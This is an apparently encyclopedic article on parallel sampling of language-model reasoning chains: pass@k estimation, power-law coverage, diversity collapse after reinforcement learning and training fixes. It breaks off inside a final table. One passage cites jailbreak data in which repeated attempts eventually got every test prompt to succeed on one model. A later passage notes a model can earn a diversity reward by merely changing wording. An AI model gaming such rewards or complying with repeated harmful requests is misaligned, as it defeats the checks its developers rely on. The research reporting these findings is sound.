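# Parallel sampling of diverse reasoning chains in language models: methods and the limits of their gains

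## What parallel sampling is and how its gains are measured

Parallel sampling is a way to get more correct answers from a language model without training it further. The model makes several complete, separate attempts at one problem, and a person or a program then uses the attempts together, for example by returning the answer that most of them reach. Each attempt produces one reasoning chain, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Ten attempts take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and the extra computation helps only if some attempts succeed where others fail.

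### Where the variety comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At every step it computes a score $z_j$ for each token $j$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model for the next step. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens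 as well, for example by sampling only from the 40 most probable. Users cannot always change these settings. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which the company's interface rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1.

One different token is enough to make two chains diverge, because the model generates everything afterwards from a text that contains it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports giving Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, at which all the answers should be identical, but the model produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The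 texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depended on how many requests the server was processing together. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

At ordinary temperatures chains diverge much sooner, though only some tokens offer a real choice. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They measured the entropy of each choice, $-\sum_j P(j)\log P(j)$, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. For about half the tokens the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was nearly certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.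 These uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forks, were often words like "wait", "however" or "suppose" that open a new step in the argument. Lowering the temperature only at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it at all the other tokens.

However, chains can differ in their text and still follow the same plan. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve a planning function. Many of the others vary the phrasing or a detail of the calculation. So random sampling reliably produces chains that read differently, but it is unclear whether they use different mathematical strategies.

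### Coverage and how to estimate it

To measure what extra attempts buy, start with a single problem and let $p$ be its success rate, the probability that one attempt at it is correct. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Researchers also call this quantity coverage, especially when they average it over the problems of a benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to score Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python programs, on 164 hand-written tasks with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Three of the tasks that they printed as examples had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and the formula gives very different prospects for them:

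| Success rate | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.17 | 0.84 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Attempts after the second barely raise the chance of solving the easy task, while the hard task seems very unlikely to be solved in ten attempts but is almost certain to be solved in a thousand.

In practice nobody knows $p$. An evaluator makes $n$ attempts, finds $c$ of them correct, and has to estimate pass@k from those two counts. Simply putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives a figure that is too low on average: $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so random errors in $c/n$ push the estimated chance of failure up more than they push it down. Making exactly $k$ attempts and noting whether any was right avoids the bias, but the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead considered every way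 of picking $k$ attempts out of the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such picks, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain no correct attempt, which gives the estimator

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose an evaluator samples ten attempts, two of which are correct, and wants to estimate pass@3. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts and 56 ways to pick three wrong ones, so the estimate is $1-56/120$, or 0.53. The naive formula gives $1-0.8^3$, or 0.49.

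The proof that the estimator is right on average is short. Exactly $i$ of the $n$ attempts are correct with probability $\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$. Multiply this by the share of picks without a correct attempt, and the binomial coefficients collapse:

$$\frac{\binom{n-i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\binom{n}{i}=\binom{n-k}{i}.$$

Taking $(1-p)^k$ outside the sum over $i$ leaves the total probability of all possible outcomes of $n-k$ attempts, which is 1. The expected share of picks that fail is therefore exactly $(1-p)^k$.

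The calculation needs attempts that are independent draws for the same prompt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that $n$ should be reasonably large relative to $k$ if the estimate is to be stable. (Its complaint is about evaluators who make one attempt, run it against $n$ tests, and then put the number of tests into the formula.)

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and the formula for a single problem does not hold for this average. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.5. The formula then predicts a pass@10 of 0.999, but the true figure stays at 0.5 however many attempts the model makes. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty between problems lowers coverage. This shortfall can look like correlation between attempts even when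 the attempts at each problem are independent.

### From a pool of attempts to one answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any answer in the pool is correct, but someone who needs one answer still has to find the correct one. For some tasks, software can check each answer, as a proof checker does for formal proofs and a test suite does for code. Mathematics problems in ordinary language usually have no such check, so they require a selector, which is any rule or model that picks one answer from the pool.

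The simplest selector is majority vote, which returns the most frequent final answer (it need not have more than half the votes). Best-of-N scores all $N$ attempts with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, and returns the answer from the highest-scoring attempt. A hybrid of the two weights each attempt's vote by its score. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give 12 five times, 7 three times and 30 twice. Coverage counts this as a success. Majority vote returns 12, and more attempts will not help if 12 is the model's most likely answer, because the vote converges to that answer. Best-of-N returns 7 only if the reward model gives its top score to one of the three attempts that reached it.

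The difference was already large for Codex. A version trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of the tasks with one attempt. With 100 attempts per task, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to choose an attempt, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token.

Majority voting over reasoning chains came a year later, under the name self-consistency. For questions with one right answer, researchers had usually decoded a single chain greedily. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 chains per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1%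 to 7.3%. The method assumes that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the chain made no real difference (74.1% at best), because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

### Coverage over ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, then tested how far coverage would rise with more attempts. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem from open models, always with the same prompt and settings, so a positive temperature was the only source of variety. Coverage kept rising from one attempt to 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1%. On MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, the even smaller Pythia-160M went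 from 0.27% to 57%.

The gains were useful in practice where tests could identify the successful attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek also fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. More attempts don't help when a model's success rate is zero or too close to it. The Pythia models, for example, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

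The 57% on MATH may include lucky guesses, because Brown and colleagues scored only the final answer, and a model that guesses ten thousand times will sometimes be right. They read 105 chains in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem and judged over 90% of them to be sound. Even on problems with a success rate of 10% or less, 11 of 15 chains were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. This is good evidence that a competent model's correct answers to easy problems usually come from sound reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of a tiny model on hard problems.

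Selection methods improved much less than coverage as the number of attempts grew. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues applied majority vote, best-of-N and the hybrid of the two to the same attempts, and the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Why average coverage follows a power law

For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage was close to a constant times a power of the number of attempts, $\log(\text{coverage}) \approx ak^{b}$, where Brown and colleagues fitted the constants $a$ and $b$ to the data. Both constants are negative because coverage is below 1 and rises with more attempts. When coverage is near 1, its negative logarithm almost equals the share of problems still unsolved, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same factor.

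This is odd, because the chance of failure on any single problem is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially and so, in the end, far faster than any power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the discrepancy to the way success rates vary across a benchmark. The easiest case to work through is a benchmark whose success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average failure after $k$ attempts is

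$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1},$$

so about 9% of the problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Now take a benchmark with the same average, on which every problem has a success rate of exactly 0.5. There 0.1% remain after 10 attempts, and after 100 the expected share is below one in $10^{30}$.

For every problem in both benchmarks, the probability that all attempts fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts, unless the success rate is exactly zero. The benchmarks differ in how many of their problems have tiny success rates. After $k$ attempts, the model has very probably solved the problems whose success rate is well above $1/k$ and has mostly failed on those well below it. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems below $1/k$ is $1/k$, so the average failure rate across the benchmark follows a power law.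 Each further batch of attempts solves the easier problems among those left, so the remaining ones are harder on average.

The same reasoning works for other distributions. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $b$ (this $b$ is the size of the exponent in the fitted law), then for large $k$

$$\text{average failure}\approx\int_0^\infty Cp^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp=C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

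The first step replaces $(1-p)^k$ with $e^{-kp}$, which is accurate for the small success rates that matter here. The second substitutes $u=kp$, and $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends on $b$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the result similarly for any distribution of difficulties with such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage can arise only from a power-law tail of success rates near zero.

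Without the tail there should be no power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the density vanishes quickly enough as $p$ approaches zero, failure falls faster than any power of $k$. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaking, which here means repeated attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. For most models, attack success followed a power law in the number of tries. It rose faster for Llama 3 8B, the model on which all 159 test prompts eventually worked, so there were no prompts that kept failing to slow the average improvement.

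Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had earlier derived a power law from a Beta distribution of difficulty (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and fitted it to the data of Brown and colleagues. The typical exponent was about 0.35, so ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of only 2.2, and halving it takes about seven times as many attempts.

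Levi could also fit the curves for large $k$ by assuming instead that the problems are alike and the attempts correlated, so the shape of a coverage curve is not enough to show which explanation is right. The spread of success rates on individual problems is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found the heavy tail that the theory requires. They also plotted failure rate against the number of attempts for single problems and saw exponential decay. If those curves come from the usual estimator, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimator depends only on $n$ and $c$ and gives a nearly exponential curve for almost any set of attempts.

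At large $k$, then, a benchmark average depends almost entirely on the problems the model rarely solves. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes that evaluators should focus their attempts on the hardest problems, because distinguishing a success rate of 0.25 from one of 0.75 provides little or no information about the rest of the curve.

It also makes extrapolation risky. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that counts of successes in $n$ attempts per problem generally determine average pass@k only up to $k=n$, no matter how many problems the evaluator adds. Estimates for larger $k$ depend on an assumed distribution of success rates. They constructed a benchmark with a finite set of success rates that, at 64 attempts per problem, produces exactly the same distribution of success counts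 as the benchmark with evenly spread rates. As $k$ grows, its failure rate eventually falls exponentially, while that of the evenly spread benchmark falls as $1/(k+1)$.

The ambiguity can be just as serious on real data. Singh and Singh used four combinations of model and benchmark from the data released by Brown and colleagues to test how tightly 16 attempts per problem constrain the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. The highest rate compatible with the counts was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% on MATH and practically nothing on GSM8K. A pass@1,000 figure extrapolated from a small number of attempts may still be accurate, but it is a forecast rather than a measurement based on 1,000 attempts.

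### Three views of what limits the gains

Researchers disagree about what limits the gains from parallel sampling. Some hold that a trained model's samples largely repeat one another, so developers must use training, prompts or plans to make the attempts differ. Others think ordinary random sampling at a sensible temperature is already varied enough. Bay and Yearick are among those who think the real limit is the selector, because the model can often produce the right answer and the hard part is recognising it among the samples.

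## The case that trained models repeat themselves

Most models used for hard mathematics have gone through reinforcement learning after their initial training on text. The usual method needs only problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. The model's weights are then updated to make chains that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its most common algorithm is GRPO. It usually raises pass@1, but it may also train the model to repeat itself, so that 256 attempts at a problem yield many near-copies of a few solutions.

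Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared it with the original, or base, model on 120 AIME problems, making 16 attempts at each. The base model's 16 chains had 15.6 different openings on average (the first 300 characters), and the trained model's had 3.2. Most of the trained model's chains began "Alright, I have this problem". The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, so the attempts were less alike than their openings suggest.

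### Why rewarding correct answers narrows a model

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, derived the narrowing from the training objective. They treat training as a search for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution has a simple form:

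$$\pi(\tau)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\tau$ is a chain, $\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are its probabilities before and after training, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The reward $r(\tau)$ is 1 if the model sampled the chain during training and the checker marked it correct, and 0 otherwise.

Gai and colleagues call the two resulting biases selection bias and reinforcement bias. Selection bias arises because a correct chain can earn a reward only if the model samples it, and the model is more likely to sample chains that were already probable. Reinforcement bias arises because the formula multiplies the probability of every rewarded chain by the same factor, so the likeliest chains gain the most probability.

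Suppose a problem has two correct chains, A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.002, and that $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3. Eight attempts include A with probability 0.83 and B with probability 0.016. If both turn up, A rises to 0.43 and B to 0.0043. A gains a hundred times as much probability as B, but the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1. If only A turns up, it rises to 0.43 and B falls to 0.0014, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If the same happens in two more rounds, each starting from the updated model, A ends at 0.87 and B at 0.0003. The chance that all 24 attempts miss B is about 97%. The mix of correct chains therefore changes because training misses the rare ones, which makes them less likely to turn up in the next round. Reinforcement bias alone would leave the mix unchanged.

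The model's success rate on this problem rose from 0.20 to 0.87. Pass@k depends only on the success rate, so it rose for every $k$. Coverage can fall only if training on some problems lowers the success rate on others.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found signs that what a model learns from solved problems also makes its answers less varied on unsolved ones. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the group's average and the problem contributes no reward signal. If problems were independent, the model would therefore behave like the base model on everything it had not yet solved, and it could never fall behind. But the same weights are used for all the problems, so learning from one can change the model's answers to another. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, counted the training problems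 solved at least once, and compared this with the number the base model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first but later fell behind, even though these were the problems it was being trained on. It had also tried fewer different answers than the base model on the problems still unsolved.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that when training samples only a few attempts per problem, even one success usually means that coverage at large $k$ is nearly complete. At a success rate of only 0.02, for example, pass@256 is already 0.994. Further updates on such a problem can barely raise its coverage, but they keep concentrating probability on the chains the model already produces most often.

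### Where the base model catches up

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Both models in each pair had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$.

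Lucky guesses could produce such a crossing, since a more erratic model makes more varied guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains that led to correct answers on problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 (they left out one ambiguous case). The samples are small, but they show no sign that the base model relied more on luck.

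Guessing is an even less likely explanation in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on CodeContests. Its pass@1 on that benchmark rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose by 5.7 points and pass@128 fell by 1.7.

Yue and colleagues concluded from their curves that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce faster, but adds no new ones. They also found that the base model assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained model's chains. Distillation, which trains a model on chains written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems their models could solve.

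The curves don't establish that conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* points out that average pass@k can fall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems, as long as it has forgotten how to solve a larger number of old ones.

### How well the crossings hold up

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, looked for diversity collapse but did not find it consistently. They compared four further-trained models with the models they were trained from on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, at $k$ = 1, 5 and 10 attempts. One of the four, S1.1-7B, was trained on written solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. At 5 and 10 attempts, most of the differences still favoured the further-trained models.

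But ten attempts are too few to settle the question. DeepScaleR-1.5B, the reinforcement-learning model with the largest gain at $k=1$ on AIME 2024, was 9.0 points ahead of the model it was trained from with one attempt, 0.6 ahead with five and 0.2 ahead with ten. On AMC 2023 it went from 6.1 points ahead to 1.7 behind. The benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so one problem is worth about three points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same model can differ by more than ten points.

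In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested statistically whether two pass@k curves cross. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point cannot show a crossing. Yang instead put a confidence band around the whole curve of differences, and counted a crossing only if the band lay entirely above zero at some small $k$ and entirely below zero at some larger one.

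Few published crossings pass a strict test. Yang tested nine public models at ordinary token limits, including the four GRPO models that Yue and colleagues used as their main examples. Just one passed, narrowly, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Only half of the problems came from a benchmark that Yue and colleagues used, and failing a strict test does not mean no crossing exists. Still, a visible crossing on a benchmark of ordinary size is weaker evidence than it looks.

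The token limit can determine whether a crossing appears. Base models tend to write longer or less focused chains, and a chain that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's chains hit the limit, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and no crossing appeared. At 16,000 tokens, a crossing was visible but failed the test, and at 32,000 it passed. All three comparisons used the same 1,000 problems.

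Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and set the limit at 32,000 tokens. With enough attempts, DeepScaleR and ProRL, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, both fell below the model they were trained from. DeepScaleR fell below it somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts, just beyond the range Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss up to 128 attempts.

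The most direct evidence comes from models that Yang trained for the purpose. He trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four variants of GRPO and measured coverage with up to 4,096 attempts on each of 3,000 new problems. All four models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained to imitate example solutions (supervised fine-tuning) outperformed the base model throughout.

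In Zhang and colleagues' comparison using Qwen3-4B, the trained model led the base model by 8.6 points at 64 attempts and 4.6 at 128, and the two were about level at 256 (61.4% against 61.6%). So the collapse in diversity is real in at least some small models, but it seldom matters to someone who makes ten attempts. It becomes a practical loss when someone makes hundreds of attempts and can check them reliably.

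### A few problems account for the loss

A problem's difficulty for the base model does not alone determine whether training raises or lowers the solve rate. In Yang's data, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Such a split lowers coverage even if the average success rate does not fall. If two problems each have a success rate of 0.01, pass@256 is 0.92 on both. If training then doubles the rate on one and cuts the other to 0.0001, the average success rate rises very slightly, but pass@256 becomes 0.99 on the first problem and 0.03 on the second, so average pass@256 drops from 0.92 to 0.51. Bay and Yearick proved in general that uneven difficulty lowers coverage in this way.

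Yang found that training improved performance on hard problems on average. Among problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the typical one that stayed solvable became two to seven times easier. The whole loss at large $k$ came from 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, on which the trained model's success rate fell to zero. Over 99% of the chains on these problems ended normally with an answer, but the model kept giving the same wrong one, which was often also the base model's most common mistake.

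A model can fail in this way because it never starts on a workable approach or because it starts on one and then goes wrong. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) argues that most measures of diversity do not distinguish between the two. To separate them, Yang gave the trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct chain from the base model. The trained model still failed to solve most of the locked problems. A better opening was not enough for these, which suggests that methods that only vary how an attempt begins may not solve them either.

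### Borrowing a few of the trained model's decisions

If training improves some decisions but narrows the model's range of outputs as a side effect, it might be possible to keep the improvement without the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a hybrid that runs the base and trained models at every step. When their top choices for the next token differ, the hybrid takes the trained model's choice. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

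The models disagreed at only about 4% of tokens. Borrowing those tokens raised pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The hybrid also kept much of the base model's variety, with 9.7 different openings in 16 attempts. A larger run gave these percentages:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
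| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

The hybrid had a higher pass@256 than both the base model and the trained model, at both model sizes. Mixing whole attempts from the two models did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues drew 92% of the attempts from the trained 4B model and the rest from the base model, a mix that matches the hybrid's pass@1, but its pass@256 was only 61.5%.

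Three quarters of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful chains were ordinary changes of wording, though forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also could not recover the gain on AIME by sharpening the base model, which means sampling whole chains in a way that favours those it already gives high probability. On hard problems, training seems to do more than make the base model's likely chains even likelier.

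The lead at 256 attempts is uncertain. The hybrid solved 87 of 120 problems (72.5%), and the 8B base model solved 82. For the 4B models, the 95% interval for the hybrid's lead over the trained model runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points, and the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. The comparison also gives each system the same number of attempts, but each hybrid attempt runs two models and its chains were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With equal compute, the base model could make several times as many attempts. Zhang and colleagues present the hybrid as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical method, and do not claim that its greater variety caused the higher coverage.

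### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so it maximises the average success rate. A developer who cares about coverage can reward the group instead, giving it a 1 if any of its $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$, the expected reward is then pass@k, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

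With $k=1$, the slope is 1 for every problem. With $k=8$, it is about 7.5 at a success rate of 0.01 and 0.06 at a success rate of 0.5. Training effort therefore shifts to problems where correct chains are rare.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, worked out how to do this with a batch of $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct. Each attempt's reward is an average over all the groups of $k$ that could contain it. A correct attempt always makes its group succeed and gets $k/n$. A wrong attempt gets the same amount multiplied by the chance that at least one of its $k-1$ companions is correct. What drives learning is the gap between the two:

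$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

With eight attempts per problem, the gap looks like this:

| Correct attempts | Gap when $k=1$ | Gap when $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.125 | 0 |

When only one of the eight attempts is correct, training reinforces it more than twice as strongly as usual. Once five are correct, every group of four contains a correct one, so all the attempts earn the same reward and training no longer favours the correct ones. This removes much of the overtraining on solved problems.

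When Walder and Karkhanis raised $k$ in training from 1 to 8, Gemma2-9B gained coverage on MATH but lost some accuracy on single attempts. Its pass@16 rose from 42.6% to 48.4%, and its pass@1 fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. For Llama3.1-8B, pass@16 rose from 56.8% to 61.9% and pass@1 fell from 51.2% to 48.6%. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing $k$ during training can improve both measures.

A pass@k reward is still the same for all correct chains for a given problem, so it doesn't raise B's probability relative to A's. The differential smoothing of Gai and colleagues raises it by subtracting $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)$ from the reward of a correct chain, where $\gamma$ sets the strength, so an unlikely correct chain gets a higher reward. With this change, their formula gives a correct chain a new probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$. If $\gamma$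 is half of $\beta$, the new probability is proportional to the square root of the base probability, and A ends up ten times as likely as B instead of a hundred times.

Restricting the change to correct chains matters because a bonus for every unlikely chain also encourages unusual mistakes. In tests by Gai and colleagues, this general bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many valid solutions, but worsened them on MATH-500. They report that the restricted version achieves better pass@1 and pass@k than ordinary GRPO, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024.

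Song and colleagues put the bonus on final answers instead, which are easy to count because the base models gave fewer than 50 different ones per problem on average. The bonus is larger for answers the model has tried less often. With this bonus alone, the model solved more training problems but did not reliably do better on new ones, perhaps because it was still rewarded for revisiting answers already known to be wrong. Versions that also penalise frequent answers, or answers repeated within a batch, improved test results up to 32 attempts, the most they measured.

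### Penalties that preserve old solutions

The KL penalty in Gai and colleagues' formula is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point, so it may seem odd that it does not prevent the narrowing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame its direction. KL divergence is not symmetrical, and the usual "reverse" form averages over chains that the new model writes:

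$$D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)}$$

The reverse KL penalty averages over the new model's chains, so a solution that the new model no longer produces drops out of the sum. The forward penalty averages $\log(\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi)$ over the base model's chains, so it grows without limit as the new model's probability of producing one of the base model's solutions approaches zero. If the base model produces two kinds of solution equally often and training shifts the split to 99 to 1, the reverse penalty is 0.64 and the forward penalty is 1.61. If the second kind disappears, the reverse penalty rises only to 0.69, while the forward penalty becomes infinite.

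Li and colleagues apply the forward penalty only to problems that the initial model solves almost every time, which they identify by sampling attempts before training. On these problems, the model keeps training on its own earlier correct chains. They apply no penalty to harder problems, so the model can change freely there. They report that models trained with the reverse penalty, or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method improved on GRPO in both pass@1 and pass@k, and reduced the loss of coverage relative to the base model.

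*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) applies a similar idea, replaying varied correct solutions during training, and reports less forgetting in two sizes of Qwen2.5. Developers can also teach a model separate modes before reinforcement learning begins.

### Different openings inside one generation

Repetition also affects models that branch within a single answer. Parallel-R1, a 2025 training method, trains a model to pause at a difficult step, write two or more separate paths, summarise them and carry on. In one version, the software prevents the model from seeing the other paths while it writes each one. The paths are meant to try different ideas, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the format.

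*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Parallel-R1 on Qwen3-4B-Base and collected 1,156 places where the model had written two paths. GPT-5-mini rated how similar the paths in each pair were, considering approach, structure, techniques and style, and gave 61.8% of the pairs a score of 0.9 or more.

To reduce repetition, Diverse Parallel Thinking adds a small reward when the reasoning paths start differently. In the main version, only the first token has to differ. Every later token depends on the first, so a different start may lead to a different solution. The reward applies in only two of every ten training steps, to keep the model from becoming more varied but less accurate.

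The paths did become less alike in wording. On AIME 2024, the Jaccard distance between them (0 when two texts use the same words, 1 when they share none) rose from 0.58 to 0.92, and the increases were similar on three other benchmarks. GPT-5-mini also judged the new paths more varied in approach and technique. Qian and colleagues did not report what share of the new paths still scored 0.9 or more. They acknowledge that two paths can begin differently and follow the same strategy, so a model can earn the reward by changing its wording.

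The gains in accuracy were modest:

| Benchmark and measure | Parallel-R1 | Diverse Parallel Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 16.5% | 18.1% |
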